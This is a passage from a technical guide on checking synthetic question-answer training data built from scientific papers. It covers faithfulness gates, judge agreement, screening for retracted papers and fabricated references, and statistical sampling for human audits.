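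On FaithDial, a high quality score did not indicate that a reply was faithful. Only 45% of the faithful replies passed the quality check with the smallest judge, and only 14% with the largest. The replies come from conversations, and a rubric that rewards helpful, thorough answers may penalise them for being short or casual.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the quality gate and the claim gate reject largely different pairs and that a pipeline needs both. Their results with the largest judge only partly support this. On pairs from a 4-billion-parameter generator, the claim gate rejected 28.1%, the quality gate rejected 60.2%, and both rejected 21.6%, so the quality gate rejected about three-quarters of the pairs that the claim gate rejected. The overlap looks small as a share of all rejections only because the quality gate rejected many other pairs. With the smallest judge, the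 quality gate rejected between a third and a half of the pairs that the claim gate rejected, which is better evidence for using both.

### Errors planted on purpose

The same team built a test set with known faults. Three Qwen3 generators, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote about 8,000 question-answer pairs from 1,500 passages. The passages came in equal parts from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. The team planted faults in about 20% of the pairs. The table shows the share of each fault type that the two gates together rejected when using the largest judge.

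| Planted fault | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contradicts the passage | 29.5% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Answer comes from the model's own knowledge | 34.0% | 49.5% | 78.4% |
| Answer does not suit the subject area | 37.3% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| Poor or unclear question | 26.3% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The gates reliably caught contradictions in pairs from the two larger generators. Answers from the model's own knowledge were harder to catch, perhaps because they can be true and fit the passage's topic. The gates may have performed better on pairs from the smallest generator than the results suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that their software, CuratorKIT, can have the generator write the planted faults itself. If they used that option here, the smallest model may often have failed to write the fault it was asked for, and in those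 cases the gates would have been right to accept the answer.

The team then compared two ways of handling rejected pairs. In the simple method, the generator answers the same prompt again, up to five times, until an answer passes both gates. The other method chooses a repair according to how badly the pair failed. If the answer has little support in the passage, the generator first tries again with a strict instruction to use only the passage. If the answer nearly passed, the generator rewrites it at different temperatures. As a last resort, the generator writes a new question. If an answer fails the quality gate, the generator rewrites it once to improve the trait that scored lowest.

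With the 8B generator and the smallest judge, 88.5% of the pairs were accepted after repair, compared with 72.2% after simple retries. The paper also reports much higher recall for the planted faults with repair, 89.3% against 48.7%, but the two figures seem to count different things. If 20% of the pairs had faults, catching 89.3% of them would mean rejecting about 18% of all pairs, yet only 11.5% were still rejected after repair. The 89.3% fits the number of rejections before any repair, while the 48.7% fits the number left after all the retries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that repair catches nearly twice as many errors.

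After a pair is rewritten for quality during repair, it goes back through the quality gate only. The rewrite is supposed to leave the facts unchanged, but no later step checks that it did. With the 8B generator, 1,555 of the 7,114 accepted pairs (22%) had been rewritten this way. The cardiology audit found that rewriting can introduce errors, so a pipeline that rewrites answers should check their claims again afterwards.

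### What filtering did for the fine-tuned model

To see whether filtering affected model performance, Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the data, mostly with about 3,000 examples. They tested it on 1,400 separate instructions and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

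| Generator | No filter | Both gates | Both gates and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4B | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8B | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Filtering raised the score by 0.016 for the smallest generator and by only 0.003 for the other two. Switching to a larger generator made much more difference. The researchers acknowledge that the differences between filters could be noise.

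ROUGE-L detects false statements poorly. Suppose the reference answer is "The drug lowered it by 4 mm Hg more than placebo." An answer that only changes the 4 to a 9 shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, in the same order, and scores 0.91. The correct answer "Compared with placebo, the fall was 4 mm Hg greater" shares only four words in the same order and scores 0.38.

Averaging over many answers doesn't solve this. If filtering corrected one such number in 3% of the answers, the average score would rise by about 0.003. The two larger generators gained that much, but small changes in wording could produce the same gain just as easily. So filtering may have removed a meaningful number of false answers, or none.

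The study's separate faithfulness score has a similar weakness. It uses BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the answer with those in the source passage. An answer about blood pressure will resemble a passage about blood pressure even if the answer gives the wrong number. The scores ranged only from 0.853 to 0.868 across all versions of the data.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that word overlap is a poor indicator of whether a passage supports a claim. For scientific claims that people had checked, supporting and refuting passages had almost the same word overlap with the claim, about 6% in each case. To find out whether filtering prevents false answers, a developer would have to ask the fine-tuned model for specific findings and check its answers.

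### Requiring a quotation

A developer can also make the generator copy the sentence that supports each claim, then have a program search for that sentence in the source. The search takes little compute, doesn't need a judge, and reliably catches invented quotations. Figuerola Hurtado's pipeline attaches verbatim evidence to each claim for this purpose.

Finding the quotation proves only that the sentence appears in the paper. In the blood-pressure example, a completion that wrongly gives the trial's result as 9 mm Hg could quote the sentence about the earlier trial word for word. A quotation can also be relevant but incomplete, as when it gives the fall of 6 mm Hg without mentioning the diuretic.

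Choosing the right text to quote is difficult for current models. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about language-technology papers using only extracts. To test it, they paired 20 search queries with five retrieved passages each and marked by hand which words, if any, helped to answer the query. Only 47 of the 100 passages contained anything relevant.

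The models' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, compare the words they selected with the words people had marked. The best general language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. Of the words it selected, 44.5% were ones people had marked, and it found 53.8% of all the marked words. A much smaller model trained specifically for the task scored 53.6. It selected fewer irrelevant words than GLM-5 but missed more of the relevant ones.

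The language models often quoted something when they should have returned nothing. With one prompt, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35 passages, although 53 had no relevant text. One query asked how many training examples researchers had removed to balance a hate-speech dataset. The retrieved passage gave statistics about the data but didn't mention removing any examples. Several models quoted from it anyway, and all the text they quoted was real. Similarly, in the earlier fisheries study, nearly all the supporting passages were real, but the models and the coders disagreed about whether the papers contained an answer.

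The scores may understate how useful the quotations were. Recski and colleagues did the marking themselves and did not measure how closely annotators agreed. They reduced one 4,700-character section to a single sentence but kept most of another passage, so a model could lose points for a reasonable choice. Generating pairs should also be easier than answering search queries, since the generator starts with a passage relevant to its question.

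A quotation is still useful because it shows a judge or a person where to look. The judge should read the surrounding passage too, in case the quotation leaves out a condition.

### Requiring two models to agree

Another check has two different models read the same paper separately and keeps only the answers they agree on. It should be good at catching invented values, because two models are unlikely to invent the same number by chance.

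In a review, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) report that using two models together reduced the hallucination rate from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The result apparently comes from Khan and colleagues, who had two 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, extract data in parallel. According to the review, a single model was about 80% accurate, while answers on which both models agreed were 94% accurate.

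If each model invented an answer 2.5% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so for the same item only 0.06% of the time, and their answers would also have to match to pass the check. A rate of 0.25% among the agreed answers therefore suggests that the models tend to make errors on the same items. If 94% of the agreed answers were accurate, invented content made up only a small part of the remaining 6% or so. In the rest, the two models presumably misread or misattributed the same things, or left out the same details. Answers on which the models disagree also have to be dealt with, and Gong and colleagues don't say how many there were.

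Running one model twice is a weaker version of the same check. The review cites a study in which repeated runs gave the same answer 94.1% of the time overall, but only 77.2% of the time when the paper did not report the information. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but the runs still agreed in most cases where the paper did not contain the answer.

Two models can also be used as judges. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged as contradicting the guidelines. It flagged 383 of them too, of which 234 were genuine errors. Requiring both models to flag a claim would thus have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the 284 errors that GPT-4.1-mini caught.

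For training data, it makes more sense to apply the opposite rule and accept a claim only if both judges accept it. In the sample of 300 accepted claims, this would have removed another 11 and reduced the estimated error rate from 3.2% to 2.2%. The estimate depends on only five errors, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. But claims that the second judge disputed were wrong about twelve times as often as the others, so they are an obvious place to start a human review. The second judge, GPT-5.4, had also written the answers, and a different model might have found errors that it overlooked.

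### Judges that agree with each other

Two judges that agree may still share a standard that people would not accept. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had AI systems answer unresolved biomedical questions and then checked their citations. Fewer than 1% of the 4,863 citations were to references that did not exist. But a judge based on GLM-5.1 classified 15.9% of the real ones as not supporting the attached claim. With Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge, the rate was 10.6%. One answer, for example, cited an eye study for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine.

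The two judges, GLM-5.1 and Opus, agreed closely on a sample of 118 citations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. They agreed less with a person who reviewed 50 citations, with a kappa of 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus. The person marked 6 citations as unsupported, while GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus marked 11. Both judges caught five of the person's six.

This comparison is small, and the reviewer was not a medical expert. As Jeong points out, the judges may have been too strict, or the reviewer may have accepted papers that were only on the same topic. The 50 citations also included extra cases that the judges had flagged or disagreed about, so agreement with the reviewer was probably lower than it would have been in a random sample. Still, the result shows that a high kappa between two models can't replace a comparison with people. In SciFactCheck's human pilot, too, the software that checked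 claims against review papers agreed with people hardly more than expected by chance.

Other judges disagree more visibly. Goo and colleagues applied five judges to the same citations in AI-written research summaries, and the share marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. In a closer comparison of three judges, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. On 208 claims with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 46% of the supported ones. A low error rate reported by a judge is therefore hard to interpret without its results on human-labeled claims.

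A developer who has some pairs known to be wrong can choose the strictness deliberately. Suppose the judge gives each pair a score for how well the passage supports it. The developer sorts the scores of n known errors from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the share of errors the developer is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 known errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the gate rejects every pair that scores no higher than the 90th known error, it should catch at least 90% of new errors on average.

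This guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues set the threshold with easy errors, in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. The check then caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of the unsupported claims in the human-labelled set. A check tuned on planted errors, such as obvious contradictions, may likewise miss the subtler mistakes that a generator makes by itself, so the known errors should come from the developer's own pipeline.

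### Training the generator to be faithful

All these checks act after the generator has written something. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained the generator itself to stay close to its source. Their system, SynPro, uses a small open model with about a billion parameters to rephrase web pages or turn them into other forms, such as questions and answers. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

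reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

where influence estimates how much a text would help the model being trained on it. For questions and answers, the faithfulness part is 1 if a small judge considers the output faithful to the page and 0 if not. The judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from 10,000 verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it gave the right verdict on 95% of a validation set.

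On 1,000 new documents, the generator's output was faithful 34.8% of the time before training, 55.0% after training without the faithfulness reward, and 96.1% after training with it. When the generator was trained to rephrase texts without that reward, its output resembled the sources less than the untrained generator's did, so rewarding quality alone can make a generator less faithful.

However, the same judge gave the rewards and measured the 96.1%. A generator trained this way learns to write what the judge accepts, which can include errors the judge misses. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time also can't establish that fewer than 4% of the outputs are unfaithful.

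Yu and Xiong ran an independent check, using other software to compare the names in each output with those in the source. The match was above 80% for 76% of the trained generator's outputs and 62% of the untrained one's. This confirms an improvement, though a much smaller one, and matching names doesn't show that the statements about them are right.

The method suits developers who use a small open generator, such as the Vicuna model in *SciQAG*. A frontier model would be much more faithful to begin with, so it would gain less. Yu and Xiong worked with ordinary web pages, so the method's effect on numerical results from papers is unknown.

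### Which check detects which error

The table shows how well each check catches each class of error from the blood-pressure example. No study has tested every combination, so some entries are inferences from how the check works. The table leaves out general quality scores because they don't use the source and can't reliably detect any of these errors. Checks against physical laws can find some wrong values and labels that the other checks miss, but only where a suitable law exists.

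| Error class | Claims compared with the stored passage | Search for the quotation or number | Agreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-recognition error | No, because the passage has the same error | No | Only if the models read different copies of the text |
| Wrong value | Often, but small differences can get through | Yes, unless the wrong number also occurs in the passage | Often |
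| Invented content | Often | Yes for numbers and quotations, no for other claims | Usually |
| Misattribution within the paper | Sometimes, if the judge checks what the number refers to | No | Sometimes, but both models can confuse the same two numbers |
| Misattribution between papers | Sometimes, if the passage shows whose result it is | No | Sometimes |
| Overgeneralisation | Sometimes, especially if the judge has to compare the scope | No | Unreliable, because many models share the tendency |
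| Dropped condition | Rarely, unless the judge sees the prompt and has to look for missing conditions | No | Unreliable, because both models may leave out the same condition |

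## Checking sources and sampling pairs by hand

A pair that is faithful to its paper can still be false, because the paper may be wrong, so developers have to screen the papers as well as the pairs. They also need people to check a sample of the accepted pairs against the papers, to estimate how many errors the automated checks missed.

### Retracted, corrected and contradicted papers

Journals retract papers that they no longer consider reliable. A developer can look up each paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, in a list of retractions. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, maintains a database that held over 64,000 retractions in May 2026.

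Checking the list is more reliable than asking a language model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. Without web access, the models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They did much better on three other papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED", but a copy downloaded before the retraction won't have that label. The models also couldn't identify unreliable papers by their mistakes. When asked whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, they answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of them, depending on the journal and the model.

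Retractions can also come late and in batches. According to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026), the journal *Bioengineered* retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 amid investigations into suspected paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Clarivate had removed the journal from its Web of Science index in May 2025, so a developer who also screened by journal could have excluded the papers 17 months earlier. Repeating the search just before training makes sense, because a journal may have retracted a paper since the generator processed it.

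Removing a claim after training is much harder. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from 91 retracted papers. They then trained OLMo-3-7B to stop giving the answers to one set. With one common method, the share of questions it answered exactly fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the other. Another method suppressed the answers to both sets in Llama 3 8B, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65 to 51. These models had learned the claims in pre-training. If a retracted paper is only in the fine-tuning set, the developer can fine-tune the original model again without that paper's pairs.

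Corrections and failed replications need more judgement. A correction usually leaves most of a paper valid, so the developer can update the text or drop only the affected pairs. When a replication fails, the original paper often carries no notice of it. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included a headline that half of social science doesn't replicate, although any such figure depends on which studies are chosen and what counts as a successful replication. For an important finding, the developer can search for later studies of the same question, or at least word the pair so that it attributes the result to a single study.

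### Fabricated references

A paper can also cite research that doesn't exist. A faithful pair from the blood-pressure passage could repeat that an earlier trial, cited as reference 14, found a fall of 9 mm Hg. If someone had made up that reference, comparing the pair with the passage wouldn't reveal it.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University looked for fabricated references in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and published the results as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Their software compared each cited title with the record under the reference's DOI or PubMed number. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.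 The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

That rate counts fake references, not affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Some papers contained several, so the share of papers with at least one was lower, at one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000.

The audit probably undercounted invented papers because it left out the 23% of references without a usable identifier, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. Practical Neurology points out that the team estimated the precision of its method at 91% but did not estimate its recall.

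Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from four archives. They searched for each title in large databases, had a language model clean up the titles that didn't match, and searched again. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only the rise above the failure rate from before language models were widely used. By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references were fabricated in PubMed Central, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in the social science archive SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

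Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so their 0.27% for PubMed Central amounts to roughly 1,400 fake references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times Topaz's figure. The references that Topaz's team left out may explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would also include the effect of any other change since 2022 that made real references harder to match. It applies to whole archives and doesn't identify individual fakes, so a developer can't use it to screen papers.

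A retraction list would miss nearly all of these papers too, because publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's team identified. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) gives an example, a paper that cited a nonexistent article by one of the site's cofounders. Preferring journal versions to preprints helps little, since 85.3% of the hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues traced from bioRxiv preprints were still in the published versions.

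Software can check references, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong details to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
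|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. But if a tool flagged even a quarter of good references, a paper with 50 good ones would get about a dozen false alarms. Someone has to check the flagged references by hand, and most may turn out to be real. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, manual checking confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as hallucinated.

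It is more practical to write pairs only from a paper's own methods and results, and to check a reference only if a pair depends on it. Review articles need the most care because they mainly describe other people's findings. In Topaz's audit, review articles also had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. To use a finding from a review, the developer can look up the original study and write the pair from that.

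Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement among experts about what a fake reference implies for the rest of a paper. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains one. Topaz thinks a correction may be enough if one or two fakes are incidental to the main findings. A developer can be stricter than a journal, because leaving a paper out of a training set doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct.

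The generator can add false references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 35.3% of the responses from five models released in 2026 were fabricated when the models had to supply references without web search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them. The pipeline should therefore always copy the citation from the paper's metadata rather than ask the generator for one.

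### How many errors remain after the gate

In an invented example of what a human audit has to measure, a generator writes 20,000 pairs from 4,000 papers, and 8% of the pairs are wrong. The gate catches 80% of the wrong pairs but also rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Wrong pairs | Good pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,600 | 18,400 | 20,000 |
| Rejected | 1,280 | 1,840 | 3,120 |
| Accepted | 320 | 16,560 | 16,880 |

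The residual error rate is 320 / 16,880, or 1.9%. In general it is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

where e is the share of pairs that are wrong before the gate, r is the gate's recall and f is the share of good pairs it rejects. The result depends heavily on recall. If the gate caught only 39% of the errors, the estimate from Masimov and colleagues' cardiology audit, 5.6% of the accepted pairs would be wrong.

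A real developer would see only the totals of 16,880 and 3,120. To estimate how many of the accepted pairs are wrong, people have to check a random sample of them. The methods for choosing the sample and interpreting the result are ordinary statistical practice.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose auditors check 300 accepted pairs and find six errors, or 2%. Another sample could easily have contained three or ten, so the developer needs a range. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small percentages, is

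[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of errors in the sample (0.02), n is the sample size (300) and z is 1.96. This gives a range from 0.9% to 4.3%, or between about 155 and 725 wrong pairs in the accepted set.

If a random sample of 300 accepted pairs contained no errors, the error rate among all the accepted pairs could still be as high as about 1%, or about 170 wrong pairs. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

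The developer should choose the acceptable error rate before the audit. To keep the top of the interval below 2%, a sample of 300 can contain at most one error. Checking four times as many pairs makes the interval only about half as wide. With 24 errors in 1,200 pairs, for example, the rate is again 2% and the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.0%. The size of the training set hardly affects the interval, so a sample of 300 would give nearly the same one for a million pairs.

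### Sampling across papers

Errors tend to cluster within papers, because a misread table or a confusing sample size can spoil every pair from a paper. Choosing 75 papers and checking about four pairs from each therefore works less well than it would if errors were scattered at random. It does save time, since reading a paper takes longer than checking one more pair from it.

Fabricated references cluster in the same way. Topaz found 4,046 fakes in 2.5 million papers. Of those papers, 246 had at least three fakes, and one had 18 among its 30 references. If the fakes had been scattered at random, only about three papers would have had more than one. Seven of the 30 hallucinated references reported in *Testing Our Foundations* came from a single paper.

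Suppose the 320 wrong pairs in the invented example came from just 80 of the 4,000 papers, four from each. An auditor who read every pair from 75 randomly chosen papers would have about a 22% chance of finding no errors. If the auditor instead read 300 pairs drawn at random from the whole accepted set, which would come from about 289 different papers, the chance would be 0.3%.

Errors tend to cluster within papers, so when an auditor finds one, the other pairs from that paper deserve a check. Any errors found this way should be repaired but left out of the estimated error rate, because the auditor didn't choose those pairs at random.

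### A second sample of risky pairs

Six errors are enough for a rough estimate but too few to show what is going wrong. A second sample can concentrate on pairs that give numbers, pairs that compare groups and pairs on which two judges disagreed, because errors are more likely in these. The extraction studies and the cardiology audit support this choice, since models often did worse on numerical outcomes than on background details, and claims that a second judge disputed were more often wrong.

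The developer can't simply add the two samples together, because the second contains too many risky pairs. Suppose a quarter of the accepted pairs are risky. The first sample of 300 has 75 risky pairs with four errors, and 225 others with two. Auditors then check another 225 risky pairs and find 14 errors. That makes 18 errors in 300 risky pairs (6%) and two in 225 others (0.9%). Weighting each rate by the group's share of the accepted set gives

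(0.25 × 6%) + (0.75 × 0.9%) ≈ 2.2%

Combining the samples without weights would give 20 errors in 525 pairs, or 3.8%, which is much too high. The weighted estimate is also somewhat more precise than the one from the first sample alone. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two errors among the ordinary pairs, so if the developer can check more pairs, they should come from that group.

### What the auditors see

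Auditors need the original PDF because the stored passage may contain the same misread digit as the pair or omit a condition from the methods section. Before they start, they should agree on what counts as an error, including how much missing detail makes an answer wrong.

Auditors should not see the judge's verdict. An auditor who knows the judge accepted a pair may read it less carefully, and the audit is meant to test the judge. Mixing in some rejected pairs keeps auditors from assuming that every pair has passed, and it also shows how many good pairs the gate is discarding. The residual error rate must exclude the rejected pairs.

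People miss errors too, as the studies of human data extraction found, so it helps to have two auditors check the same pairs independently. Suppose each finds six errors in the 300 pairs and four of them are the same, so that together they have found eight. A standard estimate of the total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, or 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, which suggests there is one error that neither found. The true total could be higher, because both auditors are likely to miss a subtle error.

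If the developer changes the prompt or the gate because of the audit, the next estimate needs a new sample. Reusing the old sample would make the pipeline look better than it is, because the developer has already fixed the errors found in it.

### A pilot fine-tune

An audit measures errors in the pairs, but it can't show how training on them will change the model. Before using the full set, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on perhaps 2,000 accepted pairs and compare it with the unchanged model. This is ordinary practice too. People should write the test questions from the papers, because the generator's questions could repeat its misunderstandings. For memory pairs, the questions should cover:

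- findings from the pilot's training pairs, in different words;
- the limits of those findings, such as whether the blood-pressure result applies to younger adults;
- findings from papers outside the training set, to see whether the model now makes up answers more often;
- facts that the unchanged model already knew.

The last group tests for the forgetting seen in the experiments on unfamiliar facts. That forgetting appeared late in training, so the pilot should run for as many passes through the data as the developer plans for the full set. The grader should compare each answer with the paper without knowing which model wrote the answer.

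Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare them. Suppose there are 200 questions about old facts. The unchanged model alone is right on 18 of them, and the fine-tuned model alone is right on 6. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned model's score is six percentage points lower, and it has probably forgotten some of the old facts.

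The developer would need a third copy, trained on corrected pairs, to tell whether wrong pairs or unfamiliar facts caused the fall. Having people check all 2,000 pairs would cost about $10,000 at Wen and colleagues' $5 per example. The pilot is also a poor way to find wrong pairs, because its training data would contain only about 38 of them at a residual error rate of 1.9%, and the test questions might not cover any of those.
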